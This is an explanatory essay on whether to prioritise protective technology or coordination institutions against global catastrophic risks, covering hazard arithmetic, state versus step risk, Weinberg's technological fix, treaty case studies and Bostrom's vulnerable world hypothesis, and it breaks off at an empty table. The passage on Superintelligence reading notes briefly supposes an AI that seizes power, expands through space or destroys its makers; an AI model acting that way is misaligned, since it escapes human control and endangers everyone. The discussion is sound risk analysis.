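# Faster technology or more time for coordination: how to choose when facing catastrophic risk

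## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Humanity can lower the risk of a global catastrophe by inventing something that protects against it, or by building institutions that stop people from causing it. Both take years. Faster technological progress may produce the protective invention sooner, but it leaves less time to build the institutions and can also create new dangers sooner. Philosophers and economists disagree about which approach should come first, and about whether faster progress in general makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

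Engineered pandemics, outbreaks of a deliberately made or altered pathogen, are a good starting case. *Unprecedented technological risks* (Beckstead et al., 2014), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, warned that wider access to synthetic biology (the design and assembly of genetic material) would let terrorist groups make pathogens more dangerous than smallpox.

A technical response might consist of broad-spectrum vaccines and cheap detection. A broad-spectrum vaccine protects against a whole family of viruses instead of a single strain, so manufacturers could stockpile it before anyone knew which virus was coming. Cheap detection, such as routine genetic sequencing of sewage, would reveal an outbreak while it was still small. Measures like these are technological fixes, meaning technologies that lower a risk without requiring most people or states to change what they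 want or do. The definition fits some fixes better than others, since people still have to take a vaccine.

The alternative is to control who can work with dangerous pathogens and what equipment and materials they can use. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of laboratory, licences for amateur biology, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of machines anyone can buy. One country with lax rules can undo much of what the others achieve, so these controls require coordination capacity, which is the standing ability of states and other actors to agree on limits, verify compliance, enforce the limits and respond together.

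The Future of Humanity Institute report gives some reasons why that capacity grows slowly. Protection against such risks is a global public good, so markets supply too little of it. Many governments usually have to cooperate. Policymakers have little or no experience to learn from, and many of the people who would benefit have no political influence now because they are children or not yet born.

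Control can also have other drawbacks. Bostrom thinks that if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, a civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world as a general defence. A critical essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that on this reasoning political liberty is a source of danger, because it helps technology advance.

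Bostrom uses separate terms for two ways of dealing with a vulnerability. A vulnerability *closes* when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the harm within bounds. The world is *stable* with respect to a vulnerability when policing or governance has changed enough to prevent the catastrophe, even though the dangerous capability still exists. He adds that a protective technology may not be possible for nuclear weapons, which would leave only governance. For pandemics, both approaches look possible in principle, so there is a choice about which to put first. There is also the question of how fast biology should advance overall, since progress brings both the vaccine and the weapon sooner.

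### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm on a global scale, though there is no agreed threshold for how large. For his own argument, Bostrom sets the threshold at an event as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Existential risk is a narrower term, covering only risks of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. The difference matters a great deal to some writers. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 argument that if a nuclear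 war caused extinction, losing everything that could have come afterwards would be worse than the deaths of everyone then alive.

The idea that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, usually called the "time of perils", is older than the argument about pace. The hypothesis is that risk is high now and will later fall to a low level if humanity survives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, name Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord among its proponents. Parfit wrote in 2011 of humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". Bostrom (2002) had already argued in *Existential Risks* that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a large comet or asteroid.

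This history raises the question of how fast technology should advance. If technology made the period dangerous, slowing technology down looks prudent, and many people who believe in the time of perils have concluded that we should. But if further technology is what ends the period, slowing down might only prolong it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner lean towards this second view. They also remark that writers have defended the time-of-perils hypothesis surprisingly little, considering how much rests on it.

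### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

To compare a short, very dangerous period with a long, mildly dangerous one, some arithmetic is necessary. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability P of a catastrophe at some point in that period is

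P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for 100 years, H is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe during the century is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Adding the yearly risks would give 20%, which is too high because the risk in year 80, for example, only counts if no catastrophe happened in the first 79 years. At the same rate, the chance is 33% over 200 years and 86% over 1,000 years.

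The timing of the risk drops out; only the total counts. Twenty years at 1% a year followed by eighty years of complete safety also makes H equal to 0.2, and also gives 18%. Or suppose that a treaty halves the 0.2% rate from the first day, while a technology would remove the hazard altogether but arrives only in year 50. Each of them, used alone, brings H over the century down to 0.1 and the probability down to about 9.5%. (After the century they part company, since the treaty leaves half of the hazard running.)

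A measure may fail, so the comparison needs its efficacy, which is the fraction of the hazard it would remove once in place if it worked, multiplied by the chance that it works. A vaccine programme that would remove 80% of the hazard if it worked, and has a 50% chance of working, has an efficacy of 40%. Once in place, it lowers the expected hazard rate from 0.2% to 0.12% a year.

Nobody knows the real rates. Beckstead reports that some people who have studied the matter put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century above 10%, but he warns that such estimates involve subjectivity and selection bias. A 10% chance over a century corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.105% a year, so the 0.2% above is only an illustration of roughly the right size.

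Humanity cannot survive forever at any constant hazard rate, however low, because H grows without limit. For humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely, the rate must fall fast enough that H stays finite.

### State risk and step risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the standard example of an asteroid. Without any means of deflection, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation, such as introducing a new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The danger comes entirely from the first deployment, so the years before it do not add to the risk.

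In the mathematical model, state risk depends on the level of technology, while transition risk depends on how fast that level is changing, and disappears if development stops.

State risk is a reason to develop protective technology sooner. If the state risk is 0.2% a year, each year sooner that the technology arrives cuts total risk by a little under 0.2 percentage points. Bringing it forward from year 100 to year 50 cuts the century's risk from 18% to 9.5%, as above. Waiting adds risk even if nothing visibly goes wrong in the meantime.

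Delay alone does not reduce step risk. If a first deployment carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, it carries that chance whether it happens in ten years or in fifty. The EA Forum entry therefore finds no presumption for or against postponing a step. Preparation lowers the risk, through testing, safeguards, and agreement on who may deploy the technology and under what conditions. This takes time, so step risk favours delay if somebody will use the time well. If no one does, delay does not help, and it could do harm if the technology meanwhile becomes easy enough for less careful groups to build.

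The distinction is usually traced to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although the EA Forum entry cites an earlier mention in Beckstead's July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. Beckstead discussed whether to work on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's general ability to deal with whatever comes, which is close to the choice between a fix and coordination capacity.

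A risk's origin does not seem enough to show whether it is a state risk or a step risk. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, but they carry some chance of war in every year that they exist, so they behave much like the asteroid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons or viruses as something that can set the hazard rate for as long as people have it. A pathogen laboratory can present both kinds of risk at once, a standing chance of accidents and an extra chance whenever its staff try something new. The EA Forum entry reasons that natural risks are typically state risks, that some human-made risks are plausibly step risks, and that human-made risks are much the larger part. Its conclusion that most of the danger must lie in transitions therefore seems too quick.

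The choice can depend entirely on whether state risk or step risk is larger, and people who agree on the definitions still disagree about the sizes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, largely because, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Kenzi Amodei objects in the same notes that astronomers can detect some 10^22 stars and have found no sign of a civilization around any of them, so there must be a barrier between a bare star and a civilization that spreads through space, and almost nothing gets past it. If that barrier still lies ahead of us, it is probably not an AI that seizes power and expands, since that expansion would be as visible as any other. Other, earlier dangers would then deserve more weight.

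This is a weak reason to hurry. The hard step may be the origin of life, which happened billions of years ago, and one participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet. Also, a danger that comes before AI need not be a state risk. If it is the first release of some biological technology, getting to AI sooner helps only if AI arrives before the release.

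### Speed, order and institutions

Arguments for "speeding up" or "slowing down" often mix three decisions: how fast technology moves overall, which technologies come first, and how much effort goes into institutions.

Acceleration, in the strict sense, means reaching the same technologies in the same order, but sooner. In his dissertation, Beckstead calls this speeding up development and contrasts it with changing the trajectory of the world's development. Delay means reaching a given technology later than we otherwise would, either by choice, as with a moratorium, or through failure, as when a recession cuts research budgets. General economic growth mostly affects overall speed, so it brings forward both pandemic vaccines and pandemic weapons.

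A government can instead change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones precede dangerous ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. For example, a government could fund vaccine research and withhold money from work that makes pathogens spread more easily, leaving the overall pace about the same. It could also train inspectors or negotiate a treaty without changing the pace of any laboratory.

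The answers can differ from one decision to the next. In a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) went through a list of things the world might want more or less of. He tentatively favored more international peace and cooperation. He wanted slower progress in synthetic biology and faster progress on methods for controlling AI. He found it very difficult to tell whether more economic growth, the item closest to overall speed, would be good. He argued that humanity wants a great deal of technology, insight and coordination in the long run, but might want more insight and coordination before it gets certain kinds of technology.

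The same talk contains a good example of how confusing the subject becomes when a single yes or no has to cover everything. Should one fund nanotechnology, the manufacture of things with atomic precision? Bostrom's chain of reasoning, parts of which go back to the engineer Eric Drexler, runs roughly as follows:

- Yes, because it would help medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
- No, because it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction.
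- Yes, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people had better get there first.
- No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
- Yes, and at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower base, runs for longer.
- No, because it would be better for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to come first, since it could remove the danger from nanotechnology while nanotechnology could not do the same in return.
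- At any rate do not oppose the funding, because opposition would alienate the scientists whose help with safeguards is worth having.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the chain ends there. Some of the reversals would remain however one put the question, because they rest on guesses about how people behave. Others occur because the subject changes from one argument to the next. The worry about lost preparation time concerns speed, the case for developing superintelligence first concerns order, and the last point concerns keeping the cooperation that safeguards depend on. Someone could accept all three and still choose a slower pace, a different order and more work with the scientists.

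## When a technological fix works

The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a harmful way, so solving it means persuading many people. Solving a technical problem involves far fewer decisions. For example, setting up the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

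Weinberg therefore wanted governments to look for inventions that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or would at least make it easier to solve. For example, an intrauterine device requires motivation only once, rather than every day like the contraceptive pill. A nuclear-powered desalination plant would give people more water without taking any from their neighbours, so they wouldn't have to give up their green lawns to save water.

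His boldest example was war, for which he thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing yet to a quick fix, because fear of annihilation would restrain leaders who were no more tolerant than before. The bomb may make a large war less likely in any given year, but such a war would be far worse with it.

Weinberg himself called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for now but can fail. He thought the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was perhaps the best example, since whoever struck first would still have a great advantage. He also agreed with his critics that fixes create new problems and that putting them into effect requires social action. In the end, he claimed that technology gives reformers more options and more time.

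Technological fixes were seen early on as a way to buy time. *Alvin Weinberg and the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) quotes a letter that Weinberg wrote to a presidential science adviser days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles in August 1965. Weinberg wondered whether a cheap engineering measure could make riots less likely for long enough for deeper social changes to take effect. Riots seemed to happen in hot weather, so he proposed air conditioners for poor neighbourhoods, which he estimated would cost $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that the proposal might be "heartless". It would not have addressed racism, poverty or policing, and the time it bought would have been useful only if the government had used it to deal with them.

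Weinberg was careful in his claims when writing for social scientists and more optimistic with classes of engineering graduates, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). By the late 1970s his doubts had grown. *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) described a "band-aid society" that applies fixes on top of earlier fixes. It added that social measures have side effects too. The American speed limit of 55 miles per hour, set to save oil, had probably saved 10,000 lives a year, but it also lengthened journeys, and more efficient cars would have saved the oil without slowing drivers down.

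### Three rules for choosing problems

Weinberg never gave a general method for telling which problems suit a fix. Daniel Sarewitz, who works on science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson offered one in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination, where research has brought great progress, with the teaching of reading, where a great deal of research has brought little. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives their reasoning, which comes down to three rules:

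- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. No teaching method does the same for reading. The result depends on training, incentives and how schools are organised.
- People must be able to judge the results by clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effects are hard to argue away, which helps doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators to act together. Reading specialists still disagree about methods, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century.
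- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had one for more than two centuries, and it came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, before there was any theory of immunity. The teaching of reading has no such core to build on.

When a problem fails these tests, they advised, governments should pay for research as a long-term gamble and should not promise a solution soon.

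Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. For example, Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard device to improve. They think the rules work better for ruling options out. In their version, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the three scores so that a zero on any rule gives a zero overall, as multiplication would. But this formula would have ruled out Volta's battery too, so a low score seems better as a reason to expect delay than as proof that a technology will fail.

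The rules also leave a lot of room for judgement. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels have become roughly ten times cheaper, while air capture remains expensive and tiny in scale. The rules may not be at fault, since they favour technologies with a standardised technical core, and solar panels are highly standardised.

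### Four cases

The smallpox vaccine passes all three tests. It eradicated natural smallpox, which was possible because the virus infects only humans. This still took a lot of cooperation. Health workers had to find outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them in every country where the disease persisted, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Eradication also created a new danger, because countries then stopped routine vaccination. Most people alive today have no immunity, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus. The last known death from smallpox, in 1978, followed the virus's apparent escape from a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

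Asteroid deflection has a clear link between cause and effect, because an asteroid whose speed changes slightly, early enough, will miss the Earth. The results are also easy to check. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and telescopes showed that the moon's orbit then took about half an hour less. The technical core is still new and has been tested only once. Deflection could remove most of the danger from objects that astronomers find years before impact, but much less of the danger from a comet found only months before.

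One space agency could deflect an asteroid alone, so deflection needs unusually little cooperation. Even so, too weak a push could move the point of impact from one country to another, and governments would want to settle beforehand who decides. The technology also creates a new danger of misuse, since anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle steer one towards it. That would require a suitable asteroid, years of work and a motive that is hard to imagine.

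Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two in a similar way, so the link between reflecting sunlight and temperature is reasonably well established. Geoengineering would remove some of the warming but not the carbon dioxide, which would go on making the oceans more acidic. It is harder to set clear criteria for judging its effects. Anyone can follow the global average temperature, but if the rains fail in one country after spraying begins, scientists may be unable to show whether the spraying caused it.

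A few rich states could probably start such a programme alone. The hard part is agreeing how much to cool the planet and then continuing for decades. If a war or a political collapse stopped the spraying while carbon dioxide was still high, the suppressed warming would return within years, much faster than it would have arrived without the programme. States might also fight over the settings. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention, the treaty on using weather as a weapon, as covering only military and other hostile uses, so it does not settle who may cool the climate for peaceful purposes.

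Missile defence does worst. Interceptors exist and have hit targets in tests, but tests cannot show how they would perform against an enemy who has studied them and adds decoys. Missile defence also removes little of the hazard unless it is nearly perfect. If an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and the defence stops 90%, 100 still arrive. Against a state with five missiles, though, the same defence would probably let through one at most.

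A defensive weapon still requires some cooperation, because it works only if the other side does not respond by building more missiles. It can also make a first strike more tempting. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may be good enough to stop the few missiles an opponent has left after being struck first, so the opponent may fear losing its ability to retaliate and fire early in a crisis. Weinberg hoped in 1966 that civil defence, meaning shelters and similar protection, would steady the balance of terror by deterring irresponsible leaders. But civil defence can also make a first strike more tempting, because a leader who believes that the population is safe has less to fear from starting a war.

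Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether the hazard adapts to the defence. An asteroid cannot change course to avoid a spacecraft, and the smallpox virus changed too slowly to escape the vaccine, but a nuclear-armed state can watch a defence being built and plan around it. Engineered pathogens are probably closer to nuclear missiles than to natural smallpox, because their makers can choose them with the available vaccines in mind.

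### How much politics a fix avoids

Weinberg's claim that a fix needs fewer decisions is often true while people are inventing it, but less often afterwards. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) attributed the trouble to political division, distrust and geopolitics, and doubted that many future threats would suit a single technology as well as a pandemic does. In an interview quoted in *Deus ex Technologica*, from Issues in Science and Technology, Francis Collins, who was retiring as head of the American National Institutes of Health, wondered whether "we underinvested in research on human behavior".

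Smallpox is a clearer case of institutions holding back a technology that already worked. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. Much of the early delay was technical, since the vaccine spoiled in hot weather. But by the early 1950s, manufacturers could make a freeze-dried version that survived in the tropics, and vaccination had ended continuous transmission in North America and Europe. The World Health Organization's member states voted for worldwide eradication in 1959, but the campaign was short of money, staff and vaccine until a much stronger effort began in 1967. That year, smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. The last natural case occurred ten years later, in 1977.

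So about fifteen years passed between the arrival of a vaccine that could eradicate smallpox and a serious attempt to use it for that. The delay was not purely institutional, because a better needle also arrived in the 1960s. In Weinberg's favour, the vaccine made the political task much smaller. Governments had to pay for a vaccination campaign and allow it into their countries, but they did not have to change how people lived. Once they properly supported the campaign, eradication took a decade.

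Cheap clean energy might come closer to avoiding politics altogether. Climate negotiators argue over how to share a burden. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the argument that there would be no burden to share if clean technology cost less than fossil fuel, because every country would want it anyway. There is some historical support for this. Sandberg notes that petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, and nobody had to negotiate an end to its use. But governments subsidised solar power for decades before it became cheap, and owners of coal mines and gas fields still lose money when it replaces their fuel. Political decisions remain, but each country can make them without waiting for the others, which can be a very large gain when the risk is global.

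Other fixes prolong the political task. Nuclear power, Weinberg's own field, is an example. He believed that breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, could solve the long-term energy problem. But he also wrote in 1978 that a reactor "simply is not something one walks away from", and that nuclear power would need institutions as lasting as those that have maintained the Dutch dikes for about 1,000 years. He suggested confining American reactors to about a hundred large, permanent sites. Society would not have to persuade millions of people to use less energy, but it would have to look after the reactors indefinitely. Solar geoengineering would also have to be maintained, though for decades or perhaps centuries rather than indefinitely.

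### Two remedies for one danger

Laboratory surveillance and vaccines could both counter bioterrorism. In his reply to Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument, Maxwell Tabarrok adds genetic improvements to the human immune system and better protective equipment, such as masks. If any of these alternatives would work, showing that surveillance would work too is not enough to justify it. Its supporters also have to show that the alternatives are too weak, too expensive or too late.

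Tabarrok goes further and argues that nearly every dangerous technology probably has at least one antidote. If a technologically mature civilization would be safe, he reasons, then later inventions must have counteracted all the dangerous earlier ones. But nobody knows whether such a civilization would be safe. The argument also uses Bostrom's very wide definition of technology, which includes ideas about coordination, so the antidote to some weapon might be a better kind of treaty. Some of his examples are also much less practical than vaccines. Against easily made nuclear explosives, he suggests blast-resistant buildings or living very far apart, which would require rebuilding most of the world's cities.

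His narrower point about bioterrorism is more convincing, and Sandberg's survey of past bans helps show when a technical fix matters most. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, and biology is moving in that direction. Inspectors can keep track of a few hundred specialised laboratories but would struggle with hundreds of thousands of small ones. A good vaccine protects people wherever the pathogen came from. Governments can both inspect laboratories and develop vaccines, and they have good reason to do so while the equipment is still expensive.

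### Estimating efficacy

Efficacy, as a single number, is hard to estimate directly. It becomes easier to discuss in parts, some of which people can measure. For a single hazard it is p × s, the chance of success times the share of the hazard removed. The effect on total catastrophic risk also depends on the measure's breadth, b, which is the fraction of all the hazard that comes from dangers it covers, and on its durability, d, the fraction of the period for which it keeps working. Finally there is the step risk, r, of introducing it. If H is the cumulative hazard without the measure, the cumulative hazard with it is roughly

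H′ = H − (p × s × b × d × H) + r

The formula assumes that the measure is ready at the start and that the hazard is spread evenly over the period.

People tend to overestimate p. Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, blame selective memory, because people remember the moon landing better than what inventors promised and never delivered. Cancer researchers in the early 1970s, they write, expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. That forecast was wrong, though Agar and colleagues go too far when they say that these drugs have hardly affected cancer deaths, since chemotherapy now cures most children with leukaemia. Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalination plants would spring up on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but they never did. A better estimate of p would start from the success rate of comparable projects,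 including forgotten ones.

Trials can measure s for a vaccine. For missile defence, s depends on the size of the attack, and for asteroid deflection, it depends on how many of the dangerous asteroids astronomers have found. Breadth also varies widely. The smallpox vaccine protects against smallpox and a few related viruses, while good masks would protect against almost anything that spreads through the air, including pathogens nobody has made yet. Asteroid deflection is highly effective against asteroids but narrow, because natural hazards are a small part of the total risk.

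Durability is low when the hazard can adapt or the protection needs constant upkeep. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus partly escaped the vaccines within a year of their introduction, though no one had designed it to. A higher s can also come with a lower d. A vaccine targeted at today's most dangerous strain may protect very well at first but lose its value sooner than a less targeted one.

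Some of the danger from a fix lasts as long as the fix does and grows with use. Weinberg gave the example of nuclear reactors, using an estimate that each reactor has a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down in a given year. With 100 reactors, that means 0.005 meltdowns a year, or one every 200 years, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, enough to supply most of a much larger world economy, it means one every two years, which he thought was probably too many. A meltdown is not a global catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses to make vaccines. This continuing risk belongs in the yearly hazard, and r covers only the risk of introducing the fix.

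Suppose engineered pandemics account for half of the illustrative hazard of 0.2 over a century. The vaccine programme with 40% efficacy (p = 0.5 and s = 0.8) would last for 60 of the 100 years, so it would remove only 12% of the total hazard (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). The chance of catastrophe would fall from 18.1% to 16.1%.

If the research carries a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure rises again to 17.0%, and about two-fifths of the benefit is lost. The world runs that 1% risk whether or not the vaccine works, so it is important to estimate p, the chance of success, accurately. If p were really 20%, the programme would cut the cumulative hazard by about 0.0096 but add 0.01 to it, leaving everyone very slightly worse off than without it.

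## What coordination capacity is, how long it takes to build and how well it works

Governments that try to control a danger by agreement can fail in the same ways as vaccine developers. They may never finish, may remove only part of the hazard, or may finish too late. The arrival of coordination capacity is also harder to date than that of a vaccine, because it has several parts and governments seldom build them all at once.

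### The parts of the capacity

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has all of the main parts, so it is a useful illustration:

- Governments need shared knowledge of the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.
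- They need a forum. Talks under the United Nations Environment Programme began in 1982 and led to a first treaty in 1985, which required little beyond research and further meetings.
- They need agreed rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries at first had to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s, and poorer countries had ten years longer.
- Verification lets each country check that the others are complying. Members report what they produce, import and export, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 those measurements revealed that somebody was making one of the banned CFCs again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.
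- Enforcement gives countries a reason to join and comply. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund pays poorer members' costs of switching to other chemicals.
- Members also need to be able to act quickly if the danger turns out to be worse than they thought. They can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without ratifying anything new. By 1992 they had gone from halving CFCs to ending production in rich countries by 1996. That is fast for a treaty, though an epidemic would require action within days.

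*Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The remaining damage will last for decades because CFCs break down slowly. The treaty had some advantages that others lack, since only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes were being developed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how much a treaty can depend on inspections. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

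A standing capacity to coordinate lets governments deal not only with the question at hand, as a single agreement does, but also with later ones that no one foresaw. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency took only five months to adopt a convention on warning each other of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. They moved this fast partly because the agency had existed since 1957 and already had staff, procedures and regular meetings. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol used its existing procedures in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

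An institution that takes a long time to build may help with several dangers, so people can easily underestimate its value if they consider only the first one it was meant for. The institution can also decline if governments stop funding it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom argues that humanity may need much more coordination capacity than it has. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

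The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes the way it governs itself. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly condemns.
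- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many mainly pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physics happens not to allow this, but no one knew that before doing the research. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people today.

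Other black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted to cause mass destruction. A technology might give such a large advantage to whichever state attacked first that even peaceful governments would be tempted to do so out of fear. It might reward billions of people for doing something slightly harmful, as fossil fuels do, but with much worse total effects. Or it might be more dangerous than its inventors believed. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

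Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world. The first is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping all of it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Restricting a few especially dangerous lines of research makes more sense, but if protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, this only delays the danger.

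The second is to change people's motives. This could help a lot when only a few governments have the dangerous power, since only those few would need to become more peaceful, but it would help little against a weapon that anyone could use. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. If that uncertainty covers between three and six factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, then halving the number (about 0.3 of a factor of ten) makes a difference in only 5–10% of cases.

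This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is a state's ability to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that this would cost around $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. Global governance is the ability to settle the most serious disputes between states and enforce the result.

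Some dangers would require both domestic surveillance and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent war, however, and Bostrom thinks it may even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations.

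Bostrom argues that governments would probably be too late if they waited for a specific danger to appear before taking such drastic steps. People have to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the institutions, and one reluctant country can delay the process for decades. Meanwhile, someone might publish a simple recipe for mass destruction, leaving only days or hours to respond. He also cites the Cold War superpowers, which both accepted that nuclear war was a real threat but built up a combined 70,000 warheads by 1986 and have disarmed only partly since.

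### The danger in the powers themselves

The main objection is that such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom concedes much of this. Surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If that lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. He also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else would in theory suffice, though few other countries would find that reassuring.

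Bostrom gives three replies. Designers could make the surveillance system work only with permission from several independent bodies. A system built carefully in calm times might also keep frightened governments from building a cruder one in a crisis. And even if the risk of tyranny rose, it might be worth accepting. But he also quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that cameras in people's homes might be used only with a warrant for many years and then come under the control of people who would abuse them. Bostrom's second reply doesn't rule this out, because the carefully built system would still exist when the next crisis came.

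The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much added risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose worldwide surveillance and governance removed 60% of the illustrative cumulative hazard of 0.2, lowering the chance of catastrophe over the century from 18% to about 8%. If one counts permanent tyranny as equally bad, a chance of about 11% that the new system would become one would cancel that gain. Both numbers are guesses, but 11% doesn't seem absurdly high for a system that watches everyone on Earth and has no rival.

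The objection is much weaker against limited forms of coordination. An inspector who counts tonnes of refrigerant gas threatens no one's freedom, but can do nothing about engineered viruses. Broader powers protect against more dangers, including ones no one has thought of yet, but would do more harm if misused. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as his proposed controls on biology, in the areas where a black ball seems most likely.

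### How long treaties take

The table compares five treaties as a rough check on the claim that agreement is slow. The dates of agreement and entry into force are on record, but the date when the world recognised each danger is a judgement.

| Agreement | Danger recognised | Treaty effort begins | Agreed | In force | Years from danger to agreement | Years from agreement to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
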